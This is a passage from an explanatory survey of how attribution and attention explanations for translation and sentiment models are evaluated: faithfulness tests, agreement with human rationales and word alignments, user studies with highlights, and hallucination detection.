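In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar looked for altered attention weights that gave the same predictions. In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), they altered the weights but not the input words, and counted how many output tokens changed. If the model relies on the weights, the tokens should change. They ran three tests: setting the largest weight to zero, making all weights equal, and shuffling the weights several times until the token changed.

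The three tests used LSTM translation models with a single attention head. In one Czech sentence, the model attended to *sto* ("hundred") when it wrote "century", but it still wrote "century" when it could not attend to *sto*. The table gives the share of tokens that changed in all three tests.

| Model | Content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Czech–English, ordinary training | 78% | 33% |
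| Czech–English, extra training | 89% | 82% |
| German–English, ordinary training | 76% | 32% |
| German–English, extra training | 89% | 86% |

Function words, such as articles and prepositions, can often be predicted from the translation so far, so the ordinary models could produce them with almost any attention weights. A heat map for "the" would still highlight some source word, because the weights must sum to 1.

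The extra training penalised the model for giving its original token a high probability when the attention weights were altered. It also raised BLEU, from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the penalty stops the decoder from relying too heavily on the prefix. A different penalty, on spread-out attention weights, roughly halved their entropy, a measure of spread, but the share for Czech content words fell from 78% to 73%.

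The effect carried over to tests that were not part of the training. This matters because training a model to pass a test usually makes that test less informative. When the training penalty used only shuffled weights, the share of Czech–English function words that changed under equal weights rose from 48% to 97%. The decoder therefore seems to depend more on attention in general. This doesn't make the heat map a faithful account of the source words, because the encoder has already mixed information between positions. Moradi and colleagues did not test Transformers, and they expect larger models to be less faithful because their decoders are better at guessing the next word.

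### Giving the maps to a student

Nourbakhsh and colleagues made the widest comparison, with eight methods, in 2026. They reasoned that if an attribution map captures how a teacher model links source and target, it should help a new student model to translate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the teacher a source sentence and its human translation, and compute a map with one score for every pair of source and target tokens.
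2. Rescale the scores for each target token to run from 0 to 1.
3. Train a student on 220,000 sentence pairs, using each pair's map to alter the student's attention scores before the softmax.
4. At test time, give the student a new source sentence with its map, and compare the output with the human translation.

The teachers were Marian-MT, with about 74 million parameters, and the multilingual mBART, with 610 million. The students had Marian-MT's architecture. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried adding the map to the attention scores, multiplying the two, averaging them, and replacing the scores with the map. Multiplication usually worked best and averaging worst. The table shows BLEU scores for multiplication in the encoder's self-attention, with English as the target. "Gradient times activation" is gradient times input applied to the encoder's last layer.

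| Map | Marian, German | Marian, French | Marian, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.82 | 27.01 | 40.68 | 26.08 | 27.12 | 40.68 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
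| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |

Attention and value zeroing performed best for every teacher and language. The mBART attention maps were less dependable than they appear in the table. For German, they lowered BLEU to between 24.2 and 25.0 with each of the other three operations. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute this to mBART's tendency to put most of its attention on the last source token.

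For the gradient methods in the comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues took the L2 norm of each token's scores over the embedding dimensions, which discards the sign. Integrated gradients therefore no longer satisfied completeness, and the results are a poor guide to its usual signed scores.

By contrast, most maps lowered BLEU when they were put into the student's cross-attention, which gives the decoder access to the source sentence. Replacing the student's cross-attention scores with Marian's attention map cut BLEU from 25.82 to 15.7 for German and from 40.68 to 13.7 for Arabic. The largest gain was 4.7 points for French, using integrated gradients with multiplication.

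This is surprising because cross-attention links source tokens to target tokens, just as the maps do. Encoder self-attention links source tokens to each other, so a score for source token 3 and target token 5 changes the attention between source positions 3 and 5. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that cross-attention fails because the map follows the human translation word by word. If the student adds an extra word near the start, every later column of the map belongs to the wrong token, and the student can't correct the shift. They suggest that the encoder benefits because it can use information about all the target tokens at once.

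A human translation may differ from the teacher's own, so these maps partly explain predictions the teacher didn't make. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Marian-MT's translations, which the student had to reproduce. Without maps, the students scored 54.55 for German, 53.38 for French and 59.45 for Arabic. The best maps, again from attention or value zeroing, raised these scores to 75.4, 83.0 and 82.8. GradientSHAP was again the weakest overall, and with some operations it lowered the French score.

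### Does a useful map have to be faithful?

Using the teacher's own output means the map explains something the teacher actually did, but a larger problem remains. The teacher reads the whole target sentence to produce the map, and the student gets that map at test time. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the arrangement an oracle setting and describing the maps as a "memory" from which the student can reconstruct the target. They use the BLEU scores only to compare methods.

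The comparison could also be misleading, because some maps may contain more information about the target than others. In principle, a map could encode the whole target. Marian-MT has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, and a column of 16 zeros and ones can distinguish 65,536. A method could therefore ignore the teacher's computation and write each target token's number into the map in binary. A student that learned this code could reproduce the target almost perfectly, even though the map would explain nothing about how the teacher works.

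None of the eight methods is designed to put information about the target into its maps, but the size of the gains suggests that the maps contain some. With value zeroing from mBART, the French student's BLEU rose from 27.12 to 63.0. Most sentences have many acceptable translations, and the source doesn't indicate which one the human translator chose. Some of the gain may also come from what the teacher learned about translation from its much larger training set.

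As a check, Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave students random maps and nearly diagonal ones. Both lowered BLEU, to 22.98 and 21.64 for German, and the researchers conclude that the useful maps must contain meaningful alignments. This is fair, but neither control contains information about the target words, so the check can't distinguish a faithful map from one that only provides hints about those words.

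In their reading, a map is useful when a Transformer can easily recover its few most important source tokens, so "the student benefits from what it can imitate". This explanation for the ranking has little to do with faithfulness. They trained another Transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce each method's maps from the source and target sentences, and measured how often it found the same top three source tokens for a target token. This overlap correlated with the students' BLEU scores at 0.88 to 0.97, although each correlation rests on only eight methods.

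If that is right, attention has a built-in advantage, since its maps come from a Transformer and go back into a Transformer's attention. This may be why it beat all the gradient methods here, though it lost to integrated gradients in He and colleagues' test and to the gradient norm in Li and colleagues' test. A faithful map of an irregular computation could score badly because it is hard to imitate. Maps that are easy to imitate can also score badly. The Attributor reproduced mBART's attention maps best of all, because the last source token nearly always ranked first, yet these maps often failed to help the German student.

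Word links from an ordinary alignment program would make a better control. It also reads both the source and the target, but it has no access to the teacher. If its links helped the student as much as the teacher's attention does, the gains from attention would not be evidence that attention is faithful.

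## Do the scores match the words people mark?

Researchers can compare the scores with people's judgements instead of testing the scores on a model. For sentiment, the usual reference is a set of film reviews in which people highlighted the evidence for each label. For translation, it is a set of links that people drew between source and target words.

### Highlighted film reviews

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected highlights to train a classifier, not to judge explanations. They reasoned that deleting a highlighted passage, or rationale, from a positive review should make a classifier less sure that the review is positive. Adding this requirement when training a simple linear classifier raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

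One of the three researchers marked an average of 8.55 passages in each of 1,800 reviews. Annotators were supposed to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it. They didn't have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries, so an attribution method that highlights a telling phrase the annotator skipped will seem wrong. DeYoung and colleagues later included the reviews in ERASER, along with six other datasets with human rationales.

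### Measuring the overlap

People's marks are yes or no, while attribution scores are numbers, so most measures keep only the top-scored tokens. Precision $P$ is the share of kept tokens that the person marked, and recall $R$ is the share of marked tokens that were among those kept. Token F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a person marks "superb" and "moving" in "a slow start but a superb and moving film", and an attribution method ranks "superb" first, "film" second, "moving" third and "slow" fourth.

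| Tokens kept | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A measure called IOU-F1 counts an explanation as a match if this value is at least 0.5, and reports the share of matches. Here the explanation is a match if the method keeps one, three or four tokens, but not if it keeps two.

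The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require a cutoff. In the example, "superb" adds 0.5 to recall at a precision of 1, and "moving" adds the other 0.5 at a precision of 0.67, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. On a long text, a random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of tokens that the person marked.

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected word-level rationales for sentences from SST-2 and DynaSent (a set of customer reviews) and for common-sense questions. They compared the rationales with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention rollout for 16 Transformer models. For each sentence, they kept about the same share of tokens as people marked on average, which was 30% for SST-2, 32% for DynaSent and 33% for the questions.

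With LRP, token F1 averaged 0.29 over the 16 models, about what random scores would get. If a person marks 30% of the tokens and a program picks 30% at random, about 30% of the picks will be right and they will cover about 30% of the marked tokens, for an F1 of about 0.3. The best model, a small version of RoBERTa, reached 0.36.

Larger models labelled sentiment more accurately, but their word scores tended to agree less with people's marks. For LRP, this decline was statistically significant on DynaSent but not on SST-2. Larger models may rely on different words than people do, or the attribution methods may work less well on them. Agreement scores can't distinguish these explanations.

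### People mark different words

Zaidan and colleagues also had four people mark a smaller set of reviews. The least thorough annotator marked 5.02 passages per review, and the most thorough marked 11.36. Of the least thorough annotator's passages, 80.1% overlapped with one of the most thorough annotator's, but only 39.7% of the most thorough annotator's passages overlapped with one of the least thorough annotator's. If we scored the most thorough annotator as an attribution method, using the least thorough as the reference, the F1 would be about 0.53, even with any overlap counted as a match.

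People can also read the same passage in opposite ways. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence that a review was positive. Another misjudged the review as negative and marked part of the same passage as support.

Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether such differences follow demographic groups. They recruited Black, Latino and White annotators in two age groups (under 36 and over 37). Annotators chose a label themselves before marking the evidence for it, since explaining someone else's choice is error-prone. One annotator from each of the six groups labelled each sentence, and the comparison covered only the sentences that all six labelled the same way, 209 from DynaSent and 152 from SST-2.

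White annotators' marks were the most similar to those of other groups, while young Black annotators' marks were the least similar on the sentiment data. The models' LRP scores agreed better with the marks of older annotators than with those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except for White annotators on SST-2. For a typical model, token F1 was 0.054 higher for the best-matched group than for the worst-matched group.

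Some of that gap could reflect how many words each group marked rather than which ones, because the number of tokens kept depended on how much the group marked. By the arithmetic above, a group that marks 35% of the words would score about 0.05 higher by chance than one that marks 30%. Jakobsen and colleagues also replaced annotators whose reported ethnicity differed from their recruitment profile, which happened often with Latino annotators, so the groups were more clear-cut than in real life.

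Disagreements between annotators are usually settled by majority vote. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined alternatives to voting in hate speech detection, a more contentious task than rating films. It used English social media posts with three annotators each and Portuguese Instagram comments with two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators scored 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments on which words to mark.

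Suppose three annotators mark "superb" and one of them also marks "moving". A majority vote keeps only "superb", while the union keeps both. A graded rationale gives "superb" a value of 1 and "moving" a value of 0.33. Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models to match their attention to human marks in these forms, and concluded that graded forms generally work better. But on the Portuguese comments, the model trained on majority marks had the best token F1, IOU-F1 and AUPRC.

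The measures can also conflict, so whether a model seems to highlight the same words as people can depend on which measure is used. With one training method on the English posts, switching from majority marks to the union raised IOU-F1 from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239.

### Too many marks and too few

Even one person's careful marks may not match what a classifier needs. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) randomly removes a growing share of tokens from each rationale. At each step, it measures how well a model can predict the label from the remaining tokens, and how much the prediction suffers when the model is given only the rest of the text.

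On film reviews and SST, the rationale supported the prediction almost as well after many of its marked tokens were removed, so those tokens were unnecessary. But when some of them were returned to the rest of the text, that text soon supported the prediction too, so the tokens were relevant but redundant. If a reviewer praises a film in eight places and the classifier relies on one, a faithful explanation will miss most of the marked words and have poor recall.

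Rationales can also leave out words that a model uses. Zaidan and colleagues found that both the marked passages and the remaining text helped their classifier learn. It had a separate weight for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks, so it could combine many weak clues that a person would not mark. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would have poor precision when measured against the rationales.

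### Links between source and target words

In translation, people mark which source and target words correspond. They sometimes divide the links into sure ones, $S$, and possible ones, $P$, which include the sure ones. If $A$ is the set of predicted links, the alignment error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

A program can turn attribution scores into links by connecting each target token to its top-scored source token. In the Dutch example from the first section, this method links *leraar*, *verliest*, *zijn* and *baan* correctly but links *De* ("The") to "her". If a person marks five sure links, one for each Dutch word, the error rate is 1 − (4 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 0.2, or 20%.

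*Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) tests attention and gradient scores on three kinds of network. People had linked the words of human translations to the source words, so the models had to process those translations instead of generating their own. The table gives error rates in percent for German to English. "Smoothed" scores average the gradients over 30 noisy copies of the input.

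| Scores | Convolutional network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Mean absolute gradient, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

Smoothing more than halved the error of gradient times input for the Transformer. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that the Transformer is so nonlinear that a gradient at one point is a poor measure of a word's overall effect. They tuned the smoothing on 30 of the test sentences, which may make the two smoothed Transformer results look better than they should, but smoothing gradient times input also helped the other networks. Smoothing the attention weights in the same way raised the Transformer's error to 55.8.

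The sign of a score matters here too. In one sentence, the German word *nur* ("only") had no counterpart in the English translation. Unsigned gradients linked it strongly to "should", while gradient times input gave it a large negative score, meaning the word made "should" less likely. People link only words that translate each other, so the unsigned score counts as an error, even though *nur* did affect the prediction.

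Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, used a form of leave-one-out that they call prediction difference. It replaces a source word's embedding with zeros and measures the fall in the target word's probability. With a six-layer Transformer, prediction difference had an error rate of 41.77 for Chinese to English and 42.81 for German to English, compared with 45.22 and 53.98 for attention in the best layer. Results for attention depend heavily on the choice of layer, and for Chinese the error rate rose to 92.13 in the last layer. For German, attention in even the best layer did slightly worse than a method that only counts how often words occur together in the training data (52.95).

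Ferrando and colleagues made a similar comparison within one layer of a German-to-English Transformer. They chose the fifth of six decoder layers because earlier work had found that the second-to-last layer tends to learn word alignment. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Measure of the encoder outputs' contributions | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
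| Vector norms | 41.4 |
| Vector norms with the residual connection and layer normalisation | 42.5 |
| ALTI contributions | 38.8 |

The attention weights did worst, partly because so much attention went to the end-of-sentence token. These results concern only how the fifth layer uses the encoder outputs, which already mix information from several source words, so they don't test the full ALTI+ scores.

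### Words that nobody links

A translation model often needs source words that an annotator would not link to the target word. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which introduced attention for translation, gives the example of translating "the man" as *l'homme*. A person would link "the" to *l'* and "man" to *homme*. But French has several words for "the", and the model must use "man" to choose *l'* over *le*, *la* or *les*.

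Verb forms raise the same problem. The German for "The children slept" is *Die Kinder schliefen*, with a plural verb. "Slept" could be singular or plural, so the model has to get the verb's number from "children" or from *Kinder* in the target prefix. An annotator would link *schliefen* only to "slept", and an attribution that correctly gave "children" the most credit would count as an error.

Links between source and target words can't represent influence from the prefix. Li and colleagues divided target words by whether the most influential token was in the source or in the prefix. Prediction difference had an error rate of about 33 in both languages for the words that depended most on the source, which were about 70% of the total, and about 64 for those that depended most on the prefix. Fast-align, an alignment program that does not use the translation model, also did worse on the prefix-dependent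 words, with error rates of 50.80 for Chinese and 38.48 for German. These words are therefore harder to align in general, but that doesn't explain the whole increase.

*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) describes an earlier distinction that explains many of these mismatches. Alignment identifies words that translate each other, whereas attention helps to predict the next word. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) also casts doubt on whether attention works as an alignment. Despite their good results, Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment to rank attribution methods, because the links are ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with clear answers, such as matching a verb to its subject.

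### Agreement and faithfulness

In Ding and colleagues' German-to-English comparison, GIZA++ has the lowest error rate, 21.0, ahead of every method that uses the translation model's gradients or attention. But GIZA++ is an alignment program that doesn't use the translation model at all, so it can't explain what the model computed. Similarly, a program that highlights every word in a dictionary of praise and criticism might do equally well for sentiment, regardless of which classifier it was meant to explain.

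Li and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict links from the translation model's internal representations, using fast-align's output as the correct answers. The add-on's error rates, 38.88 for Chinese and 39.25 for German, were lower than those of prediction difference, but Li and colleagues found prediction difference better for understanding the translation model. Muscato and colleagues included agreement with people in the training objective, so a high agreement score partly shows that the training worked.

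Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The attribution method may be wrong, the model may rely on different words than people do, or the annotator may have left a relevant passage unmarked. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that neither faithfulness nor human-like alignment implies the other, and Atanasova and colleagues' results for text classifiers suggest the same.

The usual reply is that people can't use an explanation they don't understand. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities that a good explanation needs. Sun also warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in the model's output. Plausibility is therefore valuable only when the explanation has passed other tests of faithfulness.

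Human marks can also be used to judge the model instead of the explanation. Jakobsen and colleagues use them to check whether models reach correct answers for the right reasons. If a classifier labels reviews correctly but faithful scores credit actors' names, which people didn't mark, the classifier may be relying on the wrong words. This check requires separate evidence that the scores are faithful, so LRP's near-chance agreement with people's marks is hard to interpret.

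People sometimes want the links themselves. Ding and colleagues mention translators who use word links to guide their work, and systems that insert terms from an outside vocabulary. A translator who wants to know which German word corresponds to "job" needs the right link, whether or not the model relied on that word. Alignment error rate is a suitable measure for this use.

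## Do the scores help people predict and check a model?

Some people use attribution scores to predict a model's mistakes or to decide whether to accept its answer. Comparing the scores with words that people marked doesn't show whether the scores help with either, so some researchers give people a task and measure how well they do it.

One such task is the simulation test, in which people predict a model's output. The right answer is whatever the model said, even if the model was wrong. If scores help people understand the model, they should predict better with the scores than without them. (Nourbakhsh and colleagues' experiment with student models has a similar logic, with a network in place of the person.)

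### Guessing the label from the highlights

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) reports a simulation test with film reviews from Zaidan and colleagues' collection. The model was a small neural network that labelled 83% of the reviews correctly. Crowdworkers saw a review with its 10 or 20 top-scored words highlighted and guessed whether the network had labelled it positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, from 8,100 judgements by 445 workers.

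| Source of the highlights | Network right | Network wrong | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 56.9 | 44.5 | 52.2 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 82.3 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 88.5 | 79.7 | 85.1 |
| Gradient, signed | 88.7 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 90.7 | 80.5 | 86.8 |

The middle column is the most informative. When the network is wrong, a worker who just reads the review and judges its sentiment will guess the network's answer incorrectly, which is probably why workers shown random highlights were right less than half the time. With the real highlights, they were right about 80% of the time.

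But the highlighted words were the ones that supported the network's label, so they partly gave the answer away. In one review, a disappointed fan of Steve Martin recalls how funny he used to be, and the network wrongly called the review positive. With "funniest" and "hilarious" highlighted, a worker can guess the label without learning anything about how the network would treat another review. Like the maps given to student models, highlights could encode the answer without explaining anything, such as by marking the first word of every review the network calls positive and the last word of every review it calls negative.

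The highlights could also fail to help workers predict the network's answer even when they were probably accurate. For another review that the network wrongly called positive, leave-one-out highlighted "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint", among other words. The network had learned from its training reviews to associate the two names with praise. Workers had no way of knowing this, so most guessed "negative".

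Nguyen also compared the workers' success with a removal test much like comprehensiveness, using the top ten words. The correlation was about 0.15 for reviews the network labelled correctly and 0.29 to 0.37 for those it labelled incorrectly. Nguyen calls such correlations moderate, but they are too weak for a removal test to replace a test with people, especially as workers also guessed better when the network was more confident.

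### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that avoid giving the answer away. Their forward test has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new examples.
3. They study the first 16 again, this time with explanations.
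4. They predict the outputs for the new examples a second time.

The new examples never come with explanations, so participants can improve only by learning something general about the model. In the second test, called counterfactual simulation, participants see an example, the model's prediction and an edited version of the example. They predict the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

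Hase and Bansal made correct and incorrect predictions equally common, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed the prediction.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted the outputs of an LSTM that classified sentences from film reviews. Others predicted the outputs of a network that used a table of personal facts to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five words or facts with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the presence of a certain word makes the prediction very likely. The prototype method showed a similar known example, and the decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that would change the label. The composite explanation combined all four.

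Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
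| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a clear gain. No explanation clearly helped with film reviews, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a gain or loss of several points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method produced a gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and about one would be significant by chance if no explanation had any effect.

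Hase and Bansal go too far in attributing any improvement to the explanations alone, because participants also saw the same material twice, and no group had a second round without explanations. But practice should have raised the second score, so it can't explain why scores on film reviews didn't clearly improve.

One of their examples shows how word scores can fail to help. The model gave "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" a positive label. LIME listed five words, none with a weight above 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. An edit then changed three of those words, producing "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the label became negative. Nobody could have expected this from the weights. (No critic would write the edited sentence either, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their edits read this way.)

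Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78, but improved participants' predictions of the model by only one point. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions, so people's ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of whether it helps them.

Similar doubts exist for images. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about it. The usefulness of an explanation may also depend on the task. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* tested how well explanations reveal a model's behaviour, justify its predictions and help people investigate uncertain predictions, and found that the methods had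 different strengths.

### Better decisions or more agreement?

In practice, people usually need to decide whether to follow a model's output, which they can already see, rather than predict it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in earlier studies where explanations seemed to improve such decisions. In every one, the model alone would have done better than the person and the model together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. In this situation, anything that persuades people to accept more of the model's advice will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the model.

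Bansal and colleagues chose tasks where people and model were about equally good. They picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, and a RoBERTa classifier labelled 84% of each set correctly. A third task used 20 questions from a prep book for the American law school admission test, with written explanations in place of highlights. Each condition had about 100 crowdworkers. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so they couldn't get it by copying the classifier.

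Some workers had no help. Others saw the classifier's label and confidence. Some of these also saw LIME highlights, either for the predicted label only or for both labels in different colours. The results for beer reviews were as follows.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| Classifier alone | 84% |
| Person with label and confidence | 89% |
| Person with label, confidence and highlights for the label | 88% |

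The classifier's help was useful, but showing people highlights as well as the confidence figure had no measurable further benefit. The same was true of explanations in the other two tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the predicted label tended to make people more accurate when the model was right, but on beer reviews and law questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct. The book reviews fit this conclusion less well, because highlights there improved accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot the classifier's mistakes on those reviews. The classifier made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews, so the difference between beer and books could depend on a handful of texts.

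They also tried highlighting the evidence for both labels only when the classifier was unsure. Workers then agreed less often with the advice the classifier was unsure about, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Accuracy also did not improve significantly when a researcher, rather than LIME, chose the highlighted phrases. Even so, 70% of the workers on beer reviews who saw the hand-picked highlights found the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the classifier's confidence.

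The workers' comments suggest a reason. In a sample of those who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning, while 9% mentioned using them to skim the text faster. Saving time is a benefit, though Bansal and colleagues did not measure it.

These studies used much smaller models than today's, so we can't infer from Nguyen's and Hase and Bansal's results how well people would predict a large language model. Bansal and colleagues' result depends more on how the model's skill compares with its users'. If a newer model labels reviews much better than its users do, highlights that encourage agreement could raise joint accuracy, as in the hotel study, but this wouldn't mean the users understood the model. Some recent research has moved to other kinds of explanation. In a 2026 user study of fact-checking in Sun's thesis, participants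 worked with evidence and written explanations, not word scores.

### Misreading the colours

A heat map can also mislead people who look at it carefully. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word in a random shade of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a particular word had been to the model. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the colour on the ratings from the effects of everything else.

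Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower for words in long sentences, and they rose gradually during the experiment.

Words with strong sentiment got higher ratings than their colour justified. Schuff and colleagues think people were partly answering an easier question: which words they themselves would find important. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for faults in a model, since a high score on a full stop or an actor's name is the kind of clue they need to notice.

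Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews. Apart from colour, only word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The sentiment effect did not recur with integrated gradients.

The last study also tested two remedies. One replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word the same width, which removed the effect of word length. The other used the first study's results to strengthen colours that people would underrate and weaken those they would overrate. This stopped the ratings from drifting over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other effects remained under both remedies, so bar charts are an easy but partial improvement.

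A word's neighbours matter as well. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed 100 crowdworkers sentences from Wikipedia and told them that a model was separating facts from non-facts. With random scores, they found two opposite effects:

- In a phrase such as "New York", a strong colour on "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important.
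- Next to an unrelated word with a strong colour, a word seemed less important.

Both kinds of effect appeared again with real SHAP scores, but within phrases they came from the word on the right instead of the left. That difference makes the effects hard to correct for. Jacovi and colleagues did not test a correction, and they question whether explanations should show separate scores for single words at all.

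Both teams found distortions with random scores, so the distortions have more to do with how people read the scores than with any particular model, and there is little reason to expect a newer model to remove them. The participants were crowdworkers, though, and a developer who uses heat maps every day might learn to read them differently.

### Finding differences in translations

Someone who checks a translation often wants to know where its meaning differs from the source. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) presents highlights for this purpose, which explain a model that ranks pairs of source text and translation by how much their meanings differ. The method searches for contrasting phrases in the two texts instead of scoring each token separately. For "The teacher loses her job" and *De leraar verliest zijn baan*, the ideal highlight would pair "her" with *zijn*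 ("his").

These highlights matched human marks better than token scores did on English–French texts from Wikipedia. Studies with bilingual speakers, covering three language pairs, suggest that the highlights also helped people find small differences in meaning in human translations and critical errors in machine translations.

This result is more encouraging than those for sentiment, perhaps partly because of the task. A bilingual reader who sees "her" and *zijn* highlighted can immediately check whether they differ, while a few highlighted words in a review don't settle whether the whole review is positive. But the highlights explain the comparison model's output, so they can help someone correct the pronoun without showing why the translation model produced *zijn*.

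In QE4PE, a 2025 study by Sarti and colleagues, professional post-editors corrected machine translations in which likely errors were highlighted. The highlights mark output words that may be wrong, but they do not show which words in the source or the target prefix led the model to produce them. Their effect on the editors' work is therefore not evidence about the value of attribution scores.

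## Can attributions reveal faulty translations?

If faulty translations have an unusual pattern of attribution scores, a program can detect it and warn users, who don't need to look at the scores themselves. Researchers can count how often the warnings are right. But simpler signals, such as the probability that the model gave to its own output, can also produce warnings, so attribution scores are only worth computing if they make the warnings more accurate.

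### A low source share

A hallucinated translation is fluent but unrelated to the source. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) give the example of a system that translates a sentence about the view from a window as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." If the source had little influence on the output, its share of the credit should be low, and most should go to the target prefix. Earlier studies had found low source shares when researchers gave the model an unrelated prefix. Dale and colleagues tested the idea on hallucinations that a model had produced by itself.

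They computed the source share of each output token with ALTI+ and averaged it over the translation's $T$ tokens. The simplest rival was the average log-probability, which costs nothing extra because the model computes these probabilities anyway:

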